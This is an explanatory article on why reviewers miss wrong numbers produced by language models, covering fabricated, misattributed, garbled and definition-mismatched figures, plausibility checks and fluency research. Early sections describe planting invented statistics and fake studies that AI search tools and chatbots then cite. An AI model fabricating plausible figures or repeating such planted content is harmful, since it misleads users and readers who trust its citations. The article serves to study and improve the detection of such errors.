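# Why experts miss errors in machine-generated numbers, and which checks catch them

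## Machine-generated numbers and the ways they go wrong

A machine-generated number is a figure that a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, writes into a table, estimate, dataset or report. An expert often has to approve such figures before anyone acts on them. The quickest way to check them is to read down the column and ask whether they look right. This catches numbers that are far out of range but misses wrong numbers that are plausible, and language models produce many of these.

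### A website of invented statistics

Unchecked figures can spread widely. Metehan Yesilyurt (2026), in *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable*, describes buying a new web domain and filling it in one day with about 50,000 statistics made up by a language model. Yesilyurt works at Peec AI, a company whose customers want to appear in the answers of AI search tools, and he wanted to see which bots would visit and what they would take. Seven months later he found his figures in an academic paper, an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian community of influencers. More than 330 other domains linked to the site, including Shopify's and DHL's. In the last 30 days of that period, ChatGPT opened the site's pages about 72,000 times while answering users' questions.

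The figures took little work to produce. *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Yesilyurt gave OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 lists of countries and topics and two sentences of instruction, paid about $50 in all, and checked none of the numbers. His first post on the project, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026), published in March, instead describes 60,000 pages (300 topics for each of 200 countries) that the small model GPT-4.1 nano wrote in under half an hour for less than $10. The accounts may describe different states of the site, and nothing below depends on which is right.

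According to the March post, the prompt asked the model for projections for 2026 based on industry trends, with five key statistics to a page. None of the site's figures came from a survey or measurement. Yesilyurt now calls them all false, but a few may be close to the truth by luck, and nobody has checked.

The experiment shows that invented figures can get from a cheap website into documents that people take seriously. It provides much less evidence of how the people who cited them went wrong, because nobody knows whether they checked. A citation looks the same whether an analyst compared the figure with what she knew of the market and found it reasonable, or pasted it in without a thought. There is also no count of the readers who distrusted a figure and left it out. A box on the homepage told human visitors that a machine had written the content, but Yesilyurt encoded the warning so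 that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, could not read it. Someone who opened the homepage could therefore have learned the truth in a minute, while someone who took the figure from a chatbot's answer would not have seen the warning.

Cornelißen cautions that the measurements come from Yesilyurt's own tools, that outsiders cannot verify them, and that his employer has a commercial interest in the subject. Yesilyurt also studied only ChatGPT and does not identify the academic paper. Invented material does not always spread so well. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports on researchers who planted made-up content on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools repeated one invented concept within a week, but most of the other topics did not take hold. But Futurism describes a case much like Yesilyurt's, in which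 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented a skin disease, uploaded two fake studies of it, and later found those studies cited in peer-reviewed papers.

### How a language model comes to output a number

A language model can produce a number by predicting text, copying from a document or running code. Each method has its own typical mistakes.

The model generates text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short group of digits. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces numbers in the same way as words. When the training text contains a fact many times, such as the boiling point of water, the correct digits get nearly all the probability and the answer is right. When the training text doesn't contain the fact, the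 model still has to put something after "the average company spends", and it has learned from many similar sentences what sort of number usually follows. The result is typically a number of the right size, with the usual number of decimals, that doesn't correspond to anything anyone measured. Such a number is hard to spot because the model selected it to fit the surrounding text, and a reviewer who asks whether it looks right is applying much the same test.

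A DOI, the string of digits and letters that identifies a publication in a scientific reference, is useless unless it is exactly right. Nature's news team reports that models invent DOIs both in made-up references and in otherwise genuine ones. In one set it describes, 45% of the references that corresponded to real publications contained errors, often in the DOI. Fake references also tend to combine fragments of real ones, which Joe Shockman of Grounded AI calls "Frankenstein" citations. An invented DOI looks like a real one, so nobody can tell by reading it that it leads nowhere.

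When the user attaches a report or a search tool supplies a web page, the model has a text to copy from. It still generates its answer by prediction, but the digits in the document make the same digits far more probable in the answer, so it usually reproduces them correctly. However, it may match a number to the wrong label, especially in a long table, where many cells look alike and it may take the figure from the row above. It may also drop a minus sign or turn thousands into millions.

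A faithfully copied number can still be wrong if its source is bad. In the website experiment, ChatGPT could reproduce an invented figure digit for digit and attach a working link. Yesilyurt calls this citation laundering. Cornelißen quotes him as saying that the data stayed false but "every citation made it look more trustworthy".

The model also often sees very little of the page it copies from. RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) followed 58,000 web addresses that ChatGPT retrieved and found that ChatGPT opened and read only 760 of them, about 1.3%. For the rest, it worked from a title, an address and about 200 characters of text. Text that short can include a percentage, but hardly who answered the survey, in what year and to what question. The 72,000 page openings in Yesilyurt's logs may therefore understate how often his figures reached a user, since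 an answer built from such a snippet need not leave any trace on his server.

Models do arithmetic most reliably by running code. The model writes a short program, a computer executes it, and the result comes back as text. The calculation will be correct, but the program may read the wrong column, leave out patients with missing values, or use a different formula from the one the reader has in mind. The model must then copy the result into its answer, with the same risk of error as in any other copying.

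A reader who has only the finished table usually cannot tell how it was produced, and even researchers testing the models may be unable to. Sebo and Wang (2026), in *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?*, asked ChatGPT and Claude for tables of results without explanations, and could not determine afterwards whether the models had run code.

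### Four kinds of wrong number

The examples use a small invented trial. A drug company gives a medicine to 120 patients and a placebo to another 120. Headaches occur in 18 patients on the medicine (15%) and in 9 on the placebo (7.5%). A language model then writes the results table.

A **fabricated number** is one that no measurement or computation produced. Suppose the table lists dizziness in 11.7% of the patients on the medicine, although nobody recorded dizziness. The figure is plausible for a side effect, and it passes an arithmetic check, since 14 of 120 patients is 11.7%. Fabrication can affect anything from a single table cell to a whole clinical dataset.

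A **misattributed number** is a real number taken from the wrong experiment, metric, group or run. If the table gives 7.5% as the headache rate for the medicine, the side effect seems to have disappeared. A reviewer who searches the trial report for "7.5%" will find it and may stop checking.

A **garbled number** differs from its source because of a slip in copying, rounding, unit, sign or digit order. A headache rate of 15% might become 51% or 1.5%. How easily a reader notices depends on which digit changed. Few people would accept a headache rate of 51%, but experience would not help them notice that a table had 15.7% when the true value was 15.2%.

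A **definition mismatch** occurs when a number is computed correctly but under a different definition from the one the reader assumes. Sebo and Wang found a clear case. They took two example datasets that come with the statistics program Stata, one on 74 cars and the other on the climate of 956 American cities, and replaced the variable names with neutral labels so that the models would be less likely to recognise the datasets. In May and June 2026 they gave the data to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice in each of three formats (pasted text, Word and Excel) and asked for summary statistics such as counts, means, standard deviations and quartiles. The two models gave identical answers. Of the 624 categories of results per model, 576 agreed with Stata and 48 (7.7%) did not.

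All 48 concerned quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. For car prices, Stata gave 4195 and 6342, and the models gave 4220.25 and 6332.25. Both pairs are right, because there are several accepted ways to calculate a quartile when it falls between two values, as it does with 74 cars. Stata multiplies 74 by 0.25 and rounds the result, 18.5, up to 19. The 19th car in order of price cost 4195. The models' figures match a rule that puts the lower quartile at position 1 + (74 − 1) × 0.25 = 19.25, a quarter of the way from the 19th price to the 20th. The 20th car must have cost 4296, since adding a quarter of the 101 difference to 4195 gives 4220.25. When Sebo and Wang told the models to use Stata's rule, they returned Stata's values exactly.

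The 48 deviating results amount to an error rate of 7.7% if the reader wanted Stata's quartiles, and zero if not. Sebo and Wang count no calculation errors, and they point out that the agreement might have been different with R, SAS, Python or SPSS as the reference. A reviewer would struggle to notice the difference, because the lower quartiles differ by only 0.6% and a reader who sees 4220.25 in a table of car prices has little reason to suspect it. Repeating the request would not have helped either, since the 48 results are the same eight quartile results deviating in every run, in both models and in all three file formats.

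The study is encouraging for routine statistics, but both datasets were clean and small, and the tasks were the simplest in the subject. Sebo and Wang warn against extending the result to other kinds of analysis. They also cite a 2024 evaluation by Meo and colleagues, which found that an older ChatGPT model was 85.9% accurate overall on a broader range of biomedical statistics. As models get better at arithmetic, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably come from definitions, labels and sources, because correct calculation doesn't prevent those errors.

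### What it means for a check to work

In a **plausibility check**, the reviewer judges whether each number fits their expectations, without consulting its source. This covers the whole table in minutes. A **spot-check** verifies a chosen subset of the numbers against their sources, but leaves most of the table unexamined.

Comparing checks requires two rates. The **catch rate** is the share of wrong numbers that a check flags, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of correct numbers that it flags. For example, a reviewer checks a table of 200 numbers, of which 10 are wrong, and marks 12 as suspicious. Of those 12, 4 are wrong and 8 are correct. The catch rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and the false-alarm rate is 8 out of 190, or about 4%. The 188 numbers that the reviewer lets through still contain 6 wrong ones, so the share of errors has fallen from 5% to 3.2%, which is probably a smaller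 improvement than readers would expect when they see the reviewer's signature under the table.

Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer who flags everything has a catch rate of 100% and has achieved nothing. In general, if a share *w* of the numbers is wrong, and the check has catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, then the share of wrong numbers among those it passes is

*w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)].

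When *c* equals *f*, this reduces to *w*, so the approved numbers are just as unreliable as the table was before anyone read it, however careful the reading felt. A check is useful only to the extent that it flags wrong numbers more often than right ones.

Nobody can calculate these rates in ordinary work, because nobody knows which numbers are wrong. The website experiment yields no catch rate for the same reason. Researchers therefore use **planted errors**, which they insert on purpose so that they can count how many of them reviewers find or miss.

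Checks also take time, some far more than others. Each false alarm sends someone to look up a number that was correct. Recomputing every figure from the raw data would expose most of the errors in the invented trial, but a team that does this for every table does the work twice, which may defeat the purpose of using the model. Anyone who has to sign off on such a table needs to know which checks separate the wrong numbers from the right ones, and how much time each takes.

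## What a plausibility check can detect

A plausibility check is an informal statistical test. The reviewer has some idea of what a number should be and how much correct numbers vary, and she flags any number outside that range. Most reviewers never state their limits, but clinical laboratories do, because they have too many results to read each one carefully. In *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021) calculated the percentage change between consecutive results from the same patient for 19 laboratory quantities, and set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of those changes. A result whose change falls outside the limits is treated as doubtful. Since a tenth of ordinary changes fall outside them, the laboratory should expect to question roughly one correct result in ten.

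### The argument against relying on plausibility

The case against the check runs as follows:

1. A plausibility check compares a number with the reviewer's expectations and with nothing else.
2. Those expectations come from earlier results in the field, and a language model has learned from much the same material. When the model gets a number wrong, the wrong number therefore tends to fit the reviewer's expectations.
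3. Wrong numbers then look like right ones, and the catch rate falls towards the false-alarm rate.

In the extreme case where wrong numbers have exactly the same distribution as correct ones, the same share of each falls outside the reviewer's limits, wherever she sets them. Stricter limits therefore raise the catch rate and the false-alarm rate equally, and the numbers she approves are as likely to be wrong as those in the full table.

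Real cases are less extreme. In general, a check's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of right and wrong numbers, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. How well the check works therefore depends on how much the wrong numbers differ from the right ones, given what the reviewer knows.

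### A worked example

Suppose the reviewer of the invented drug trial expects about 40% of the placebo patients to report some side effect. Her expectation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and correct values in trials like this one vary by that much. She flags any value below 30% or above 50%, which is more than two standard deviations from 40%.

If values are normally distributed, an expert who flags any value more than two standard deviations from the mean will flag about 4.6% of correct values. She will flag the same share of invented values if the model draws them from the same distribution. If an error raises correct values by 3 points (0.6 standard deviations), she will flag about 8.5% of them. She will catch almost every slipped decimal point, such as one that turns 40% into 4% or 400%.

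The **likelihood ratio** of a flag is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate. It measures how many times as likely the reviewer is to flag a wrong number as a right one. The odds that a flagged number is wrong are the odds before the check multiplied by this ratio. If 5% of the numbers are wrong, the odds before the check are 1 to 19. The table gives the results for each kind of error, assuming that all the errors are of that kind.

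| Kind of error | Catch rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Flagged numbers that are wrong | Unflagged numbers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated from the same distribution | 4.6% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Shifted up by 3 points | 8.5% | 1.9 | 9% | 4.8% |
| Tenfold decimal slip | almost 100% | 22 | 54% | almost 0% |

Flags are worth following up when the errors are decimal slips, because more than half of the flagged numbers are wrong. If the errors are fabricated numbers, a reviewer who looks up the flagged figures would find no more errors than by looking up the same number of figures at random.

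Better limits help only a little with the 3-point shift. Flagging everything above 41.5% catches 62% of the shifted values but also flags 38% of the correct ones, and no other limits give a wider gap between the two rates. No sensible reviewer would use this rule, which also requires knowing in advance that the errors go upwards.

A more realistic limit accounts for the consequences of false alarms and missed errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, treats checking as a problem in signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. Its rule is to flag a number when the likelihood ratio for that value exceeds the odds that it is correct, divided by how many times worse a missed error is than a false alarm. With odds of 19 to 1 and a missed error ten times as bad as a needless lookup, the threshold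 is 1.9. In the example, the reviewer should then flag anything above about 46.9%. She would catch only 22% of the shifted values, at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%.

### Errors inside the expected range

Whether a plausibility check catches an error depends less on the size of the error than on whether the wrong number is itself plausible. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts Philippine economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. An economist would have no reason to object to either. Most definition mismatches also produce plausible numbers, like the quartile of car prices that differed from Stata's by 0.6%. Misattributed numbers are often plausible too, because neighbouring rows of a table tend to hold values of similar size. Garbled numbers may be plausible or implausible.

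The argument holds for fabricated numbers only if they resemble real results, and there is some direct evidence that they can. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model change one detail in each of a set of correct answers to medical questions. For example, a threshold of 60 in a sentence about coronary plaque became 50. About 31% of the changes were to numbers or doses. Three annotators with biomedical training then saw 120 pairs of answers, one true and one altered, along with a snippet of text retrieved by a search. Their majority verdict scored 53.3 on a scale where guessing gives about 50.

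That result overstates the difficulty of ordinary review. Kwok and colleagues kept only the alterations that had already fooled a language model, and when annotators checked the sample against the full sources, about 14% of the supposed fabrications were not clear factual errors. The comparison with automated detectors is more useful. Without the correct source passage, no detector scored much above 60%, while a strong model that had the passage reached 91%. Changed numbers were also among the easiest alterations to catch with a source, because the detector could check whether a dose appeared in the passage. A change that is very hard to detect by judging plausibility can therefore be easy to find by checking the source.

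Fabrications may look more typical than the truth. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators rated the plausibility of programming mistakes. A language model's imitations averaged 4.27, and real students' mistakes averaged 3.78. The model mostly produced clean, textbook misconceptions, while the students' were messier, and errors with a single identifiable cause scored higher on the rating scale. The study covered code, so it doesn't establish whether invented measurements would also look more typical than real ones.

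If numbers do follow the same pattern, though, the check can mislead the reviewer. Suppose the fabricated side-effect rates have a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 5. She then flags only 1.2% of them, compared with 4.6% of the correct values. A flagged number would be less likely to be wrong than an unflagged one, and she would spend her time questioning real data.

*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared real measurements from an unusual electrical circuit with data that a language model generated, either from a few basic parameters or from a full description of the procedure. With the full description, the model's voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, too low to reach the range where the circuit's characteristic behaviour appears. A physicist who knew the circuit would probably have noticed. Both generated datasets also obeyed the relation between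 voltage, current and resistance far too exactly for separate measurements, but detecting this requires a calculation. The paper concludes that such models cannot produce valid data for genuinely new experiments, though one circuit is limited evidence for such a broad claim. The results do give some reason to think that plausibility checks work better on unfamiliar material, provided that the reviewer's knowledge of it is better than the model's.

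Human and machine expectations may also overlap less than the argument assumes. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one genuine and one with the findings changed but the text still coherent. The experts picked the genuine abstract 63.4% of the time, and the language models 81.4%. The difficulty of the abstracts for the experts correlated only weakly with their difficulty for the models (0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another). Noise in the human answers may explain some of that gap. But a specialist can still find a false result odd when a model rates it as likely, so the catch rate need not fall all the way to the false-alarm rate.

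### Errors outside the expected range

A computer can still easily catch unit slips, misplaced decimal points and impossible values. Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (2008), in *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, ran automatic filters over data that a clerk had typed in from 6,446 medical charts. The height filter flagged anything under 140 cm or over 195 cm. Of the 416 ages flagged, 11 were wrong, compared with 1 in a random sample of 800 records. Flagged ages were therefore about twenty times as likely to be wrong, though this estimate is very rough because the random sample contained only one error. Even so, 97% of the flagged ages were correct. Of the 827 heights flagged, 38 were wrong.

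When errors are rare, most flags are false even if the test is good. For example, when a blood sample carries the wrong patient's name, every result from it is misattributed. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts the frequency of this error at about 1 in 1,000 samples, which is probably an underestimate. At that frequency, even with the likelihood ratio of 22 from the worked example, a flagged sample would have only a 2% chance of carrying the wrong name. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) reviews a study in which fewer than 4 in 1,000 alarms from the usual change limits pointed to a real swap. Staff who find nothing wrong hundreds of times in a row may reasonably start to dismiss the alarms without checking.

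A reviewer catches an impossible value only by noticing that it is impossible, which sometimes requires comparing it with another part of the report. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested language models that had to weigh conflicting sources, some of which contained impossible statistics, such as a margin of uncertainty far too narrow for the method described. These statistics had about 74% of the influence of valid ones. Asking a second model for a quick opinion on the table therefore doesn't guarantee that even this kind of error will be caught.

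### What a specialist adds

A specialist can often predict a value more precisely. Suppose that details of the trial's design let her predict the side-effect rate with a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 5, and she narrows her limits to 36% and 44%. Her false-alarm rate is still 4.6%, but she now catches 31% of the 3-point errors, up from 8.5%. If the model's fabricated values don't reflect those details and have the wider standard deviation of 5 points, she also catches 42% of them. The weakest point of the argument is its assumption that fabricated values match the reviewer's expectations, and expertise can make that assumption false.

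A plausibility check can help detect swapped blood samples. Lorde and colleagues describe a study in which 50 laboratory professionals compared six blood results with the patient's results from within the previous week and judged whether someone had swapped the sample. Half of the samples had been swapped, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The professionals were right 77.8% of the time. A patient's own recent values give a much narrower range of expected results than the normal range for the population, and six results together reveal more than one. The best computer model was right 92.1% of the time on the same task, so the results contained some information that the professionals missed.

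In research, expectations are often much vaguer. *SciPredict* (2026) asked experts to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and they were right about 20% of the time. But their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. A reviewer may therefore have a fair idea of which rows of a table she can judge by eye. General standing in the field is a poorer guide. In the neuroscience test, the 20% of answers with the highest self-rated expertise were only 66.2% correct, compared with 63.4% for all answers.

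A specialist's expectations can be too narrow. If she believes correct values vary by 2 points when they really vary by 5, her limits of 36% and 44% will flag 42% of the correct numbers. She will catch half of the 3-point errors and may feel that the check is working well. But the likelihood ratio is now 1.2, lower than with her old, looser limits.

More reviewers won't correct this if they have all learned the same things. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted which version of a web page had done better in real trials with visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and a majority vote got 24 of 50 correct. Yet their judgements were strongly correlated, at 0.54. By a standard formula, that makes the 15 experts equivalent to 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8, independent opinions. Predicting a winner from screenshots is a different task from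 reviewing a table, but the same arithmetic applies, so 15 people approving a report may amount to fewer than two independent checks.

### True surprises and expected falsehoods

A plausibility check flags correct numbers that are surprising, which are often the reason for doing the study. It also misses wrong numbers that everybody expected.

The time needed to multiply two large *n* by *n* tables of numbers grows as *n* to some power, which a long-standing conjecture put at 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 that the power is 9/4. A reviewer who had seen "9/4" in a machine-written summary a year earlier, and judged it by what they expected, would have wanted to correct it to 2.

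The harm depends on what the reviewer does with a flagged number. If she looks it up and it turns out to be correct, she loses some time. If she deletes it, or asks the model to try again until the answer looks reasonable, the approved results will vary less than the real ones. In the worked example, removing everything beyond two standard deviations shrinks the spread of the correct values from 5 points to 4.4. Future reviewers who learn from those results will expect an even narrower range.

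Tests of reviewers need to account for this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside planted errors.

### The EduPanel experiment

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both rates in an experiment with planted errors. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first watched 12 videos and scored each on ten criteria without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and its written reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the AI could be wrong, but did not disclose that they had altered some of its scores.

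Each altered score differed from the AI's original by at least two points. The researchers dropped alterations that viewers could not have recognised from the video, or where the experts had no clear consensus, which left 26 planted errors. They compared these with 80 AI scores that were correct to within a point. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as a flag.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 4.4. In a table where 5% of the numbers are wrong, a flagged number would have about a 19% chance of being wrong. The experts caught 29% of the errors of two points and 41% of those of three. They caught only 55% of the four-point errors, in which the AI appeared to give the top score to something that deserved the lowest, or the reverse.

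The experts did worse than the simple statistical model predicts. In the first round, their scores for the same item had a standard deviation of about one point, so the planted errors were about two, three or four standard deviations in size. A reviewer who strictly applied the two-standard-deviation rule would catch about 50%, 84% and 98% of these, respectively. The comparison is rough, since the scores are coarse and the AI's original score was sometimes a little off. But the shortfall is large enough to suggest that the experts did not hold firmly to their own expectations once they had seen the AI's score and reasons.

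They revised only 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But an expert who has already scored the video and thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to leave her own score alone. Nobody asked the participants to correct the AI's scores or decide whether to release them, so we cannot tell from the experiment what they would have done with a report awaiting their approval.

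One of the videos also shows that reviewers can miss an error when they have no expectation to compare it with. Its narrator said DNA is copied during the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but the copying happens before the division starts. The AI flagged the mistake, whereas all 12 experts accepted the explanation in the first round, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

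Ratings of teaching videos are an imperfect stand-in for data. The experts' task was in some ways easier than reviewing a results table. They had watched the video and judged the item themselves before seeing the AI's score, which also limited anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. The smallest planted error covered half the length of the scale, and errors were far more common than they would be in most reports. The task was harder in other ways, because a score for pacing is partly a matter of taste and has no source to check it against. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, and a single researcher, who had read the AI's comments, settled the reference scores. With 12 videos and 26 errors, a repeat of the study could easily produce different percentages.

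The 44% therefore should not be used as an estimate for datasets or financial tables. The tendency for larger errors to be caught more often is more likely to carry over, since the statistical argument applies to any kind of number. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also found this tendency after inserting 357 errors of varying severity into astrophysics and machine-learning papers and having AI systems review them. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. The strongest found 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors, and the weakest missed most of the blatant ones.

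## Why fluent and precise presentation lowers scrutiny

The EduPanel experts may have missed so many planted errors partly because the AI gave written reasons for each score. Most of the evidence below on how presentation affects belief comes from trivia questions, so applying it to a results table takes some inference.

**Fluency** is how easily someone reads and understands a statement or table. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes perceptual fluency, how easily a reader recognises what is on the page, from conceptual fluency, how easily they work out what it means. A crisp font improves perceptual fluency, and familiar column headings improve conceptual fluency. Fluency also depends partly on what the reader has just seen, so a plain table feels easier to read after a messy one.

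Fluency is not evidence of accuracy, since a clean printout and a blurred scan of the same table contain the same errors. Fluency also differs from familiarity, which comes from having seen something before, although familiar material is usually easier to read. It differs from confidence too. A chemist may be sure of a figure in a barely legible notebook because she took the measurement herself.

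### Ease of reading and judged truth

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, explain how easy reading could lead people to believe a claim. People know that familiar material is easier to read, so they take whatever reads easily to be familiar, even if only the font makes it easy. They assume that other people believe a familiar claim and that it is therefore probably true. Once a claim seems true, they have little reason to search their memory for anything that contradicts it. This last step is the most damaging for a reviewer, because she never makes the comparison that a plausibility check depends on.

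Checking clear writing less closely is reasonable when such writing tends to come from people who know the subject. But a language model's sentences are just as smooth when a percentage is invented as when it is real.

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements about famous and obscure cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in easy-to-read blue or red, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

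The difference was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. *Processing of veracity cues* notes that perceptual fluency has been studied much less than repetition. According to *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, fluency tends to sway people most when they know little about the subject. Few undergraduates know where Osorno is, so the experiment probably overstates the effect on a specialist reading about her own field.

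Repetition also makes a statement easier to read, and its effect on belief is larger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements they had seen before as truer, by 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for small studies. The effect varied considerably with the type of statement and the instructions people had when they first saw it. A machine-written report often gives the same figure in the summary, the text and a table, so a reviewer may see a wrong number three times before deciding whether to approve the report.

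### When the reader knows better

An expert's knowledge may not cancel the effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in statements that contradicted what participants knew, as well as in statements about unfamiliar facts. To explain this, they compared two models of how people judge a false statement.

Let *F* be the probability that fluency settles the judgement, *K* the probability that the reader retrieves the fact that refutes the statement, and *G* the probability of guessing "true" when she has nothing to go on. If fluency acts first, she accepts the false statement with probability

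*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*.

If knowledge acts first, the probability is

(1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*].

An expert accepts far more false statements if fluency acts before knowledge. With illustrative probabilities of 0.9 for knowing the answer (*K*), 0.3 for relying on fluency (*F*) and 0.5 for guessing "true" (*G*), she accepts 34% of false statements if fluency acts first and 6.5% if knowledge does. Under the fluency-first model, she would still accept 30% even with perfect knowledge.

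Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) refined both models and found that they explained the older data about equally well. Its two new experiments with 324 people, designed to tell the models apart, favoured the knowledge-first model. The 2015 paper's title therefore overstates the current evidence, though repetition can still sway people who know the facts.

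The dispute makes no difference for many wrong numbers in a table. A reviewer knows no fact that rules out a headache rate of 15.7% when the true rate is 15.2%, so *K* is close to zero. Both formulas then reduce to *F* + (1 − *F*)*G*, which is 65% with the same illustrative values.

### The Moses illusion

People also overlook errors that they could easily correct. Most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although they know that the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this in 1981 (described in Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*). Their participants knew that some questions might be faulty and knew enough to spot the faults, yet they answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. When Erickson and Mattson moved the wrong name to the start of the sentence and asked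 whether the statement was true or false, the share of missed errors fell to 26.5%. The effect disappeared when the wrong name had no connection to the story, such as Nixon.

The usual explanation is partial matching. The reader first checks whether the sentence roughly fits what she remembers, and looks closely only if that check fails. Moses passes in place of Noah because both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God. Similarly, a headache rate taken from the placebo column should pass because it has the right unit, size and number of decimals. A rate of 400% would fail, as Nixon does in place of Noah.

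Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and always offered "can't say" as an answer. On average, the students chose it for 7.88 of the 20 faulty questions and 2.12 of the 20 sound ones. If "can't say" counts as flagging an error, they caught 39% of the faulty questions and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound ones, close to the 44% and 10% in EduPanel. The similarity may be a coincidence. Some students will also have missed errors because they didn't know the facts, since a separate group from the same student population could supply the correct name or term only about 70% of the time. Later experiments in the series offered money for correct answers, which reduced the illusion only slightly, so carelessness explains little of it.

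In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017), graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both fields and watched for errors, such as the one in "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (they were searching for gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own subject, but they still missed some, even when the wrong words were in bold and underlined. They are unlikely to have skipped a word in bold, so they probably read it without comparing it with what they knew. A reviewer can likewise read a wrong number without noticing the error, even when she knows enough to correct it.

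These experiments do not show whether ease of reading contributes to the illusion. Song and Schwarz tested this by printing the questions in either black Arial or a grey script font. In the first experiment, with 32 students, 15 of the 17 who read the clear font gave the wrong answer to the Moses question (88%), compared with 8 of the 15 who read the script (53%). In the second, 60 students answered a question about Joshua, instead of Jonah, being swallowed by a fish. With the clear font, 47% missed the error, compared with 23% with the script.

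These results don't justify printing reports in an ugly font, because the difficult font seems to have made people doubt their first answer whether it was right or wrong. Song and Schwarz also asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, a question with no error in it. Correct answers fell from 88% with the clear font to 53% with the script in the first experiment, and from 63% to 50% in the second, a drop that could be chance. In a review, a difficult font could lead people to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, without making them better at telling wrong numbers from right ones. The groups were so small that the percentages are very rough.

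### Decimals and tidy tables

Numbers also vary in precision, a cue that trivia questions mostly lack. A colleague who says that 47.3% of customers renewed has presumably counted, while one who says "about half" may be guessing. This inference works because people seldom bother to invent a decimal. If 80% of measured figures have a decimal and only 10% of guesses do, a decimal makes the odds that a figure was measured eight times higher.

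A language model weakens the link between precision and measurement because the figures it invents also tend to have the usual number of decimals. If its invented figures have decimals as often as its real ones, the ratio falls from 8 to 1, and a reader who still treats decimals as a sign of competence will trust the figure too much.

None of the experiments described so far varied the number of decimals, so they do not establish the extent to which readers make this mistake. Some evidence suggests that the form of a statistic can change whether people believe it, even when the underlying fact is the same. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites research in which people more readily believed that "61 percent of German women are unsatisfied with their appearance" than that 39 percent are satisfied. But that effect comes from the negative wording, and both versions are equally precise.

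A precise figure is also easier to challenge. Nobody can refute "about half" without the data, but 47.3% must be wrong if fewer than 55 people answered, because no smaller group can produce that percentage, even after rounding. Readers can make this check only if they ask how many people answered, and a figure that looks carefully measured may discourage them from asking.

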